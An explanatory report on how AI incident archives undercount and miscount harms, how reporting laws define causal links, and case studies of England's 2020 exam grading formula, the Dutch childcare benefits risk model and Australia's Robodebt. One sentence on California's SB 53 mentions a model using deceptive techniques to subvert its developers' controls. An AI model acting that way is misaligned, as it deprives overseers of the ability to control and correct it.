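The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates more of the work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. This finds far more events than a small team of editors could, but it misses any that the press doesn't cover.

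A single record in any of these archives is decent evidence that a certain kind of harm can happen. A hospital about to buy a triage model can look up what went wrong with similar ones. Adding the records up, however, causes problems.

#### Which harms reach the press

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of how incidents in the AI Incident Database come about, warns that journalists favour events that grab attention or fit a current debate. The database therefore probably contains too few cases of what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a system works as its designers intended but hurts people because of where it is used. For example, Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched staff to expected customers and left workers with hours that varied dramatically from week to week. As of March 2023, more than 99% of the database's reports were in English, according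 to Hoffmann and Frase.

Some harms stay hidden until someone sues. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities received, and many lost hours although their health hadn't changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Without the lawsuit, an incident archive might have had only complaints about cuts to record.

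The OECD is suitably cautious about its own data. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage rises, falls or comes and goes. These are trends in news coverage, so an increase in stories about deepfakes may not reflect an increase in deepfakes.

#### A rising count and a missing denominator

AI incidents reportedly rose by 55% in 2025, to 362. The count depends on how many times people used AI (*E*), how often a use led to an incident (*r*), and what share of incidents reached the record (*d*):

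$$N = E \times r \times d$$

Suppose people used AI 40% more in 2025 than in 2024, and the press and editors caught a 20% larger share of incidents. With no change in the rate of harm, the count would have risen by 68%, since 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. If the count rose by only 55%, the rate would have fallen by about 8%, whereas the same rise with no change in use or detection would mean the rate had risen by 55%. Nobody can tell which happened without figures for use and detection, which the archives don't have. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure. The same problem affects comparisons between companies, because a firm with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more incident records than a careless firm with a thousand.

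Counting incidents by the year they were added to a database can put a harm in the wrong year. Hoffmann reports that editors added 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and the time of writing, bringing the total to more than 1,200. Judging by its number, incident 1057 was probably one of them, though it records antisemitic image-search results from 2017.

There is also no fixed unit to count. Editors attach every report about one event to one record, and they can file repeat events as "variants" of the first if the system, causes and harms are much the same. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because a popular model can produce thousands of similar incidents, too many to write up individually. As a result, one record may describe a single car crash and another the thousands of families affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

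#### Disputed and outdated records

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise a record when later reporting undermines it, and to reclassify or remove it if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, but this depends on someone noticing the problem. Wang and colleagues had to correct about 30% of the agent incident records they checked. Even when editors return to an old record, they don't have to research again which systems were involved. Merging two entries for the same company can also change that company's total when nothing new has happened.

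#### Association and cause

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, the AI Incident Database 47, and a third archive, AIAAIC, the other 141. The researchers gave each incident one primary "failure mode", the one they judged most directly implicated:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
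|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues then counted how often each failure mode occurred with each kind of harm. They present these pairings as a "documented association, not causal mechanism", and explicitly reject reading the counts as proof that organisations cause most AI harm to children and that models cause little. They fitted no statistical models and tested no hypotheses, and the archives contain no comparison group of children who used similar systems without coming to harm.

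The coding was also uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, two coders' agreement on failure modes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Firm conclusions usually require agreement above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders had most trouble separating violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both disputes fall within a single row of the table, so the broad split may be more reliable than the finer codes.

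But the split depends heavily on the rule that each incident gets only one code. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before armed officers responded, but the totals leave out this contributing cause. If they had coded the missing check as the primary failure, the case would have moved from the third row to the first.

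Hoffmann allowed several mechanisms per incident and, in a random sample of 200 incidents of all kinds, linked 89 (about 45%) to AI failure, defined broadly enough to include errors, malfunctions and bias. The other mechanisms were failures of human oversight, integration harm, misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed to do harm. In 48 incidents there wasn't enough information to tell misuse from harmful design. The gap between this 45% and the 15% for children's incidents may partly reflect real differences between those incidents and the rest, but the coding rules alone could produce much of it.

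### How close a link the law requires

Governments that require companies to report incidents have to specify how strong the connection with the AI must be. Some require very little.

| Rule or scheme | Required link between the system and the harm |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system |
| CSET's definition | The harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently |
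| EU AI Act, "serious incidents" | The incident or malfunction led to the harm "directly or indirectly" |
| US rule on medical devices | The device may have caused or contributed to the death or serious injury |
| US crash-reporting order for automated driving | None, if the system was in use shortly before the crash |

As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the EU's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 of the Act allows two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. The word "indirectly" in the definition is broad and, on an ordinary reading, would cover a triage score that led a clinic to send a patient home, even though one person wrote the rule about low scores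 and another followed it.

The American rule on medical devices requires a manufacturer to report when it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if the cause is uncertain or a user made an error. If a nurse misread the screen, for example, the event can still be reportable, and the regulator can ask why the screen was easy to misread.

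The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), went further in a 2021 order. Companies had to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system had been in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A car waiting at a red light could qualify when another driver ran into it. The 30 seconds matter because systems can switch off just before impact, and a rule that covered only crashes with the system still on would have let companies leave those cases out. Hoffmann cites an NHTSA investigation that found many crashes in which a car's autopilot had handed control to the driver less than a second beforehand.

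California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report one kind of event even if it causes no harm. They must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

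#### Why a report is not a finding

A low threshold makes sense for reporting because a regulator can discard an irrelevant report but can't investigate an event it never hears about. Suppose 1,000 patients suffer serious injuries after doctors use an AI diagnostic tool, and the tool contributed to 50 of those injuries. If the manufacturer must report whenever the tool may have contributed, it might file 400 reports that cover 48 of the 50. If it must report only when it has proof, it might file 40 reports that cover 30 of them. The regulator would miss two cases under the first rule and 20 under the second.

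Blaming the tool for every injury on the longer list would usually be wrong, because the tool played no part in 352 of the 400. Even in the other 48, it might have passed on an error from an old record or given good advice that a tired doctor misread.

Timing is another reason to keep the threshold low. A company with two days to report will seldom have finished a root-cause analysis, let alone a counterfactual replay. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission therefore asks for little at first. Its template has questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. People filling in the OECD's proposed form would say from the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and could choose from categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error. Their answers would be easier to compare, but early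 ones may be guesses.

Companies will also report less if each report counts against them. Under the medical device rule, filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the injury. McGregor and colleagues make a similar case for a tier of "issues" below incidents. If regulators waived penalties for companies that reported issues, those companies would have a reason to disclose first and argue about the classification later.

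Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting duties burden both the companies and the authorities, especially if people have to review each report by hand. Some of the researchers they cite would still require reports of every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe when added together.

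## Case: the 2020 exam grading algorithm in England

CSET's scheme doesn't count statistical formulas as AI, so it would leave out one of Britain's best-known disputes about an algorithm. In August 2020, about 275,000 students in England received grades for A-level exams they had not sat. Pupils take these exams at 18, often to get into university. A statistical formula, not a machine-learning model, had produced most of the grades from each school's past results. A teacher could have done most of the calculation on a spreadsheet. Ofqual, the exams regulator, abandoned the formula four days after the grades came out.

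The government had cancelled the exams in March because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. The education secretary directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years.

*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) explains that Ofqual wanted rankings as well as grades because teachers are better at comparing pupils with one another than at predicting their exam results. A teacher who overestimates every pupil by one grade may still rank them correctly.

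### One class, step by step

Suppose 20 pupils were due to take A-level history at an invented school, where 60 had taken it over the previous three years. ("Class" here means everyone taking the subject at the school that year.) Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. The formula predicts the share of the class that will get grade k or better:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

It starts with c, the share of past pupils who got that grade or better. It then adjusts for prior attainment, which for A-levels means pupils' average results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by GCSE results and worked out how each band usually did in each subject. In its worked example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 1.1% of the bottom band. Applying these rates to the school's past pupils gives p, and applying them to this year's pupils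 gives q. If this year's pupils have better GCSE results than past pupils, q is higher than p and the prediction rises.

The remaining term, r, reduces the adjustment when GCSE records are missing. Here the exam boards could match only 16 of this year's 20 pupils to their records, so r is 0.8.

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pupils with this grade or better (c) | 5% | 15% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
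| Expected of past pupils from their GCSEs (p) | 6% | 20% | 42% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Expected of this year's pupils (q) | 7% | 25% | 52% | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| Prediction for this year (P) | 5.8% | 19% | 48% | 74% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Pupils with this grade or better | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 |

The boards then assign grades in the order of the teacher's ranking. The top pupil gets the A*, the next three get As, the next six get Bs, and so on. The teacher had submitted two A*s, three As, seven Bs, five Cs and three Ds, so the formula lowers eight of the 20 grades. It moves the pupil in last place from a D to a fail, because 5% of past pupils failed and this year's better GCSEs barely change that share. In a class of this size, the formula uses the teacher's ranking but not the teacher's grades.

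In the last step, the exam boards can adjust grade boundaries to control how many pupils nationally get each grade. They first give each pupil a notional mark, on a scale with 100 marks per grade, based on how comfortably she falls within her grade. The pupil ranked fourth gets 511, just above the 500 needed for an A. If too many pupils nationally had As in history, the boards could raise the A boundary to 512, and she would get a B.

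Small classes were an exception, because a handful of past results is a poor guide to three or four new pupils. To measure size, Ofqual used an average that gives most weight to the smaller of the two groups:

$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

For the history class, H is 30. The formula decided the distribution of grades when H was above 15, and the teacher's grades stood when it was below 5. In between, Ofqual blended the two. A class of six with 18 past pupils has an H of 9, so the teacher's grades would count for 60% and the formula for 40%.

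### What happened to the grades

| A-level grades in England | Exams, 2019 | Teacher grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or better | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |

The calculated grades matched the teachers' grades in 58.7% of cases and were higher in about 2%. They were one grade lower in 35.6% and at least two grades lower in 3.5%. Most pupils take several A-levels, so the share of pupils with a lowered grade was larger than the share of grades lowered. In a later study for Ofqual, *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues found that 68% of candidates had at least one grade below their teacher's, and 10.3% lost three or more grades in total.

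Pupils in small classes did better. In German, about 70% of schools had classes small enough for the teacher's grades to stand, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, only 9% of schools had classes that small, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

This helped some types of school more than others. The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, to 48.6%, and by 2.0 points at comprehensives, to 21.8%. In sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes tend to be large, it rose by only 0.3 points, to 20.8%. Ofqual replied that results for different types of school also diverge in normal years. Comprehensives started from a much lower level than independent schools, so the proportional increase was similar at both, about a tenth. At the colleges it was less than 2%.

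Ofqual had foreseen that grades in small classes would be generous. It could have offset them by lowering everyone else's grades, but that would have penalised pupils in large classes for other teachers' optimism, so it let the national results rise instead. This protected pupils in large classes from a direct loss, but they still had to compete for university places with pupils whose grades were not set by the formula.

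The formula could also deny a top grade to an unusually strong pupil at a school with weak results. Suppose nobody at a school has earned an A* in history for three years, and this year's class of 20 includes one pupil from the top tenth of the country at GCSE. In Ofqual's worked example, 36.1% of such pupils get an A*. If her classmates resemble earlier pupils, she adds 0.361 of an A* to the prediction, or 1.8% of the class. The formula awards one A* among 20 pupils only if the prediction reaches 2.5%, so she misses it unless the national adjustment raises her grade, even if her teacher ranked her first and gave her an A*. If the class had a second pupil like her, one of them would get an A*.

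Before results day, Ofqual tried to find such pupils. According to *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, its later report on outliers, a search based on GCSE results flagged 0.4% of entries and one based on teachers' grades flagged 0.3%, or roughly 2,000 to 3,000 grades. But Ofqual couldn't tell a brilliant pupil whose calculated grade was too low from a very good one whose teacher had been generous, since their records could look identical. It left these cases to appeals.

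*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading models in all four UK nations, was critical of how little human checking regulators had done on individual results. It called the concern about grades far from the teacher's prediction "predictable". Checking a few thousand cases by hand might have led Ofqual to ask schools for more evidence before pupils opened their results, though it would not have established the right grade in each case.

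### Exams, teachers and the formula

How bad these results were depends on what we compare them with. We can compare them with exams to ask what pupils lost when the government cancelled them. Teacher grades are a better comparison for judging Ofqual's own decision, because by the summer it was too late for Ofqual to run exams.

Exams aren't perfectly reliable either. In 2018, Ofqual published estimates of how often ordinary marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's marking would. The estimates ranged from 96% for a maths qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. A pupil can also be lucky or unlucky with the questions.

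Ofqual tested 11 versions of its approach by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 results. The version it chose was among the most accurate and was also easier for the exam boards to run. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Its accuracy in predicting exact grades fell in a similar range to the accuracy of exam marking, and Ofqual described the two as "broadly comparable" in its interim report.

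This comparison favours the formula because it assumes that schools ranked their pupils correctly. Studies have found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and exam grades, which are good but leave room for mistakes. The average also doesn't show which pupils the errors affected. An examiner can misjudge any pupil's essay, but the formula was most likely to misgrade pupils who differed from their school's previous pupils.

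Teachers' grades have errors too. Past research suggests that about half of teachers' estimates are right, a third too high and a sixth too low. In 2020, almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. This is reasonable for one pupil, but it inflates grades overall. If four pupils could each get an A on a good day but one will have a bad day, a teacher who doesn't know which pupil that is will submit four As. An exam would result in three As, and so would the formula, but the formula would lower the grade of whoever was ranked lowest.

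Defenders of the formula can point out that its grades seem to have matched teachers' grades more often than exam results do. Ofqual's report on outliers reproduces an older comparison of 60,824 teacher estimates with exam grades in five A-level subjects. In that comparison, 49% of the estimates matched the exam grade and 8.8% differed from it by two grades or more. In 2020, 59% of teachers' grades matched the formula's and about 3.5% differed by two or more, partly because teachers' grades in the smallest classes were accepted automatically.

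The critics answer that a pupil who does badly in an exam has at least sat it, and can ask for her script to see where she lost marks. The history pupil who failed could find nothing in her own work to explain the result, because the formula did not use it. Ofqual later accepted this, and wrote that differences from teachers' expectations are tolerable in a normal year because they come from evidence that students produce.

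### Did the formula widen gaps between groups?

Many people believed that the formula had penalised poorer pupils. Noden and colleagues tested this by asking who was most likely to lose three grades or more compared with their teachers' grades. They looked at pupils taking three A-levels, all in classes of more than 15.

The differences between groups were small. At a typical school, the chance of losing that much was 14.5% for a white boy, 15.7% for a white girl, about 16% for an Asian boy and 17% for an Asian girl. After accounting for school and subjects, the researchers found no evidence that poverty, special educational needs or home language made a difference. Differences between schools explained more than 30% of the variation, and pupils' characteristics explained less than 1%.

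Before the researchers adjusted for school, Black pupils' odds of losing three grades or more were 20% higher than white pupils'. Afterwards they were only 4% higher, a gap that chance could easily explain. The researchers interpret this to mean that the school mattered and ethnicity did not. It is good evidence that the formula treated pupils in the same school alike. But the formula's main input was the school's past results. If it cut more grades at the schools that Black pupils attended, adjusting for school would remove that effect from the comparison.

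The study also can't test the complaint about small classes, because it left those classes out. Nor does it follow that a group that lost more grades was harmed more. If teachers were more generous to that group, the larger cut might have brought its grades closer to what exams would have shown. No one can check this, because students didn't sit the exams.

Ofqual's equalities analysis of December 2020 used a different baseline, the exam results of the previous two years. According to Noden and colleagues, it found that neither the teachers' grades nor the calculated ones had widened existing gaps between groups. The only significant change at A-level was that girls caught up with boys. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the formula widened the gaps much. It mostly preserved them, as Ofqual had intended. Ofqual stated in its interim report that standardisation was not meant to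 reduce existing inequalities.

### Sorting the complaints

With ordinary exams as the baseline, the main complaints lead to different findings.

| Complaint | Finding | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A strong pupil could not get a top grade at a school with weak past results | Created by the formula | An exam would have graded her own work |
| A pupil failed because earlier pupils had failed | Created by the formula | The same |
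| Small classes got more generous grades | Created by the exception to the formula | Examiners mark by the same standard whatever the size of the class |
| Schools with weak results got weak results again | Inherited from differences between schools | The gaps were already there in 2018 and 2019 |
| Nearly two in five teacher grades went down | Produced by policy | The government wanted a distribution that the teachers' grades did not fit |
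| Nobody could be sure a grade was right | Exposed in ordinary examining | Markers often disagree about grades in normal years too |

The lowered grades caused most of the anger, and the formula is the weakest candidate for their cause. Teachers had put 37.7% of entries at A or better, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Returning to the 2019 figure meant taking an A or A* away from about 90,000 of the 718,276 entries. A panel of retired headteachers with the same instruction would have had to do the same, so the policy of matching 2019 explains why so many grades fell. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, nevertheless told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

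The formula still determined which pupils lost out. A panel could have read coursework or called the school about its one outstanding history pupil, although it would hardly have had time to do this for every pupil. The policy and the formula both contributed to the loss of her A*, and changing either one might have prevented it.

It is also harder to tell inherited harm from created harm for one pupil than for a school. Suppose 5% of a school's pupils usually fail history, and the algorithm gives 5% a failing grade in 2020. The school's failure rate is inherited, but if the pupils had sat an exam, a different pupil might have failed, or nobody might have.

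The dispute also exposed the uncertainty in ordinary exam marking, which had been on record since at least 2018 but which few pupils had reason to think about. Exams can also go wrong in more basic ways. *Pearson rebuked over A-level maths paper failures* (Booth, 2026) reports that Ofqual rebuked the exam board Pearson for preventable failures in a 2025 maths exam that tens of thousands of pupils sat. These problems don't excuse the formula, but any comparison should be with exams as they actually run, including their errors.

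### The return to teacher grades

On 17 August, four days after the A-level results came out, Ofqual told the exam boards to give each pupil the higher of her teacher's grade and her calculated grade. GCSE pupils, whose results were due three days later, never received results based on the calculated grades alone. The other three UK nations, which had used different models, also went back to grades based on teachers' judgements.

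The change repaired the harms that the formula had created for individuals. The strong historian got her A*, if her teacher had given her one, and the pupil in last place got her D. The change also undid every other reduction, including those that had corrected generous grading. About 38% of A-level grades in England were now at A or better. Pupils whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly were at a disadvantage, because nothing corrected for generous grading at other schools.

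That disadvantage is hard to measure. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that teacher grades were on average about half a grade higher than the results of earlier years. Grades rose slightly more at independent schools, and seem to have risen slightly more in small classes too. Schools with weaker past results gained most, probably because their pupils had more room to move up. But most patterns between groups did not change. Pupils' earlier exam results were by far the strongest predictor of their grades, and the other measured characteristics of pupils and schools together explained less than 1% of the variation at A-level. The study can't show whether particular schools were unfairly generous, because there are no exam results to compare their grades with.

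When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". That summer, about 44% of A-level grades in England were A or higher, a share that had risen by about three-quarters in two years. Teachers were now grading work that pupils had done instead of predicting exam results, so more generous marking may not explain all of the increase. Still, universities had a harder time telling the strongest applicants apart.

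The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies might now avoid statistical models for fear of another backlash, even where a model would help, and it quoted the education secretary's promise as a sign of this. Its review also gives those bodies some reason for caution. All four nations' models failed to win public confidence although they differed in design, which suggests that better calculations alone would not have won confidence in Ofqual's. The Office thought the exam regulators had placed too little emphasis on the models' limits in public and had shown their methods to too few outside experts. It also advised anyone who commissions a model to ask whether people will accept its results even if they are "right".

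One of its recommendations is that the roles of the person who commissions a model, typically a minister, and the officials who develop it should be clear from the start. In 2020 the education secretary set the aim, Ofqual designed the formula and the exam boards ran it. A pupil angry about how the formula treated her school had a complaint against Ofqual, but only the government could have allowed grades to rise.

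## Case: benefits fraud systems in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan

Governments in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan took years to drop the systems they used to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefit claims. By then they had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The software had a different job in each case. To tell the cases apart, we can ask what the system did, what people or laws decided, what would have happened without the system, and what the official inquiries blamed.

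| System | Method | What it did | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk-classification model | Machine learning | Chose childcare and housing benefit applications for staff to check | 2013 to 2019 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed arithmetic | Calculated debts from averaged income | 2015 to 2019 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Automated comparison of records | Made findings of fraud, often with no staff involved | Fully automatic from 2013 to 2015 |
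| Dutch student grant profile | Three criteria that officials chose | Ranked students for checks and home visits | Drawn up in 2010, suspended in 2023 |

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs. The Benefits department of the tax administration pays the allowance in advance, and until 2011 it could check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which officials who found an error could set the allowance at zero, and the parent then had to repay everything she had received.

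Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The allowance covers €9,000, and a parent pays only €500 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportional rule, she would keep 95% of the allowance, because 95% of the costs were paid, and repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she had to repay the full €9,000. If officials thought she had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, they also refused her a personal repayment plan. She then had 24 months to pay, and could lose her car or her home if she failed.

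Software did not require any of this. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation and includes the highest court for such disputes, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that the Benefits department had to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause.

When officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it and checked every one of them. In 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed benefits using fake addresses, the tax administration set up a team called CAF to pursue organised fraud. The department also got an extra €25 million for checks, which it had to recoup every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. For years the courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach, and the inquiry found that they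 had applied the law more ruthlessly than its text required. The Council of State ended the approach with a ruling on 23 October 2019.

#### What the model did

The department began using its risk-classification model in April 2013. Developers trained it on correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application or change from 0 to 1 using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Every month staff received the highest-scoring applications and decided what to do with them, but they couldn't see which indicators had produced the scores.

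One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020) documents its use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax administration said it went back to 2013. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreign applicants must be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The data protection authority ruled the use of the citizenship indicator unlawful, because a less intrusive method would have been enough, and discriminatory, because the distinction had no objective justification. By then the department had removed the indicator because it no longer improved the predictions.

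Another indicator also partly reflected nationality, though less visibly. It measured how long someone had held a citizen service number, which shows roughly how long they have been in the country. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2022), the ministry acknowledged the link with nationality and reported that the people selected were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

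Staff also used nationality without the model. In July 2013 an official requested monthly data on the nationality of all applicants, to spot sudden increases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that in two fraud investigations the department retrieved a list of every applicant with a particular nationality. Removing the model would therefore not have ended the unequal treatment.

#### How much of the harm ran through the model

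The ministry's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that a risk classification model selected childcare allowance cases for manual review 26,054 times between 2014 and 2019. Staff stopped the allowance in 39% of these cases and reduced it in 24%. The selections covered 20,022 people, of whom the state had recognised 4,451 as victims of the childcare benefits affair.

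These 4,451 people are a small share of all recognised victims. The government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that it had paid recognised victims just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, an average of about €40,400 each. That implies some 42,000 victims, of whom the model had selected about one in ten. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the count of 4,451 is about two years older than the total and leaves out selections made in 2013. But most victims seem to have got into trouble without being selected by the model.

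In 2024 the department, by then renamed Dienst Toeslagen, examined whether staff had treated people more harshly after the model selected them (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*). It compared 600 childcare files that the model had picked with 600 that staff checked because the allowance was large. After it excluded files chosen because the parent was a known victim, 146 of 500 people in the model-selected group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the large-allowance group. The department concluded that nothing pointed to harsher treatment.

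This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased allowances from both groups, so they could compare how staff handled the files but not whether the model's selections led to more stopped or reduced allowances. Staff sent reminders more often in the model's cases, but they also marked more of those parents for future manual checks (233 of 600, against 186). The baseline is also appropriate only for parents whom staff would have checked anyway. Parents whom nobody would have checked without the model should be compared with parents who weren't checked.

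The model and the repayment rule each made the other more harmful. In an example with invented figures, the model raises the chance of a check from 1% to 3% for the parent who left €500 unpaid, which raises her expected loss from €90 to €270. If the model stayed but the rule were proportional, her expected loss would be €13.50. Removing the model would therefore prevent two-thirds of the €270 loss, while changing the rule would prevent 95% of it.

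#### What the inquiries blamed

The 2020 committee blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts. It said little about the model, but that isn't evidence that the model was harmless, because parliament had excluded risk profiles that included nationality from the committee's remit. A second inquiry covered what the first had left out. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), again held all three branches of government responsible. It also found that risk-based checks had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that officials had made matters worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores.

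Score sharing makes it harder to separate the model's effects from those of the manual investigations. The ministry admitted in its 2022 letter that the scores had gone to a screening team that helped to start CAF investigations, although it had told parliament the opposite four months earlier. Nobody has shown how many group investigations a score helped to start. If the department's other checks are the baseline, the ruinous repayments look mostly like inherited harm. The model itself directed more checks at people without Dutch nationality, which counts as increased harm if staff would otherwise have chosen more evenly. It is uncertain whether they would have, given what staff did with nationality lists.

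### Robodebt

In Australia the calculation itself was wrong. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Anyone who appeared to have earned more than they reported had to explain the difference, and if they couldn't, the department claimed a debt. According to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion, in Australian dollars, from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million of this.

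A hypothetical example shows why averaging fails. Tom, a warehouse worker, earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. Then the work ends, and for the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. He reports everything correctly. In this simplified system, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 in a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
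|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit Tom received | None claimed | $500 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | $50 |

Averaging makes it look as if Tom was earning $1,000 a fortnight while he was out of work, and should have received only $50. The alleged overpayment is 13 × $450, or $5,850, out of the $6,500 he received. He actually owes nothing. For anyone who reported honestly, the false debt is

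$$D = \sum_{t \in C}\left[B(y_t) - B(\bar y)\right]$$

where C is the set of fortnights in which the person claimed, B(y) is the benefit due on pay of y, and ȳ is the average. If pay is the same every fortnight, D is zero. The method therefore works for people with steady wages and fails for those with irregular ones, who are likely to be common among people who move in and out of benefits. It also can't tell Tom from someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it.

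#### An unlawful policy

The law required officials to look at what a person earned or received in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with this. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need a change in legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal which said no legislation was required. The Royal Commission found, in passages that the court quotes, that the draft didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure.

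The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, therefore treated averaging as a decision that people had made and software had carried out. The software did the arithmetic correctly, and a caseworker averaging by hand would have got the same false debt for Tom. The commissioner's preface, reprinted in *Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The government continued the scheme even after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt.

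#### What automation added

A caseworker using this method would have made the same mistake about Tom, but not about nearly as many people. The government had gone from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by the weeks before Christmas 2016, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. If a caseworker could obtain payslips and check 25 cases a week (an invented rate), 20,000 notices a week would have required 800 caseworkers. The scheme avoided that expense by leaving the people accused to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs that had ended years before.

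Caseworkers might also have noticed that the answers made no sense. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the automation as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". A caseworker who had phoned 50 people like Tom might have told a manager that something was wrong with the method, but a manager who had already ignored legal advice might not have listened.

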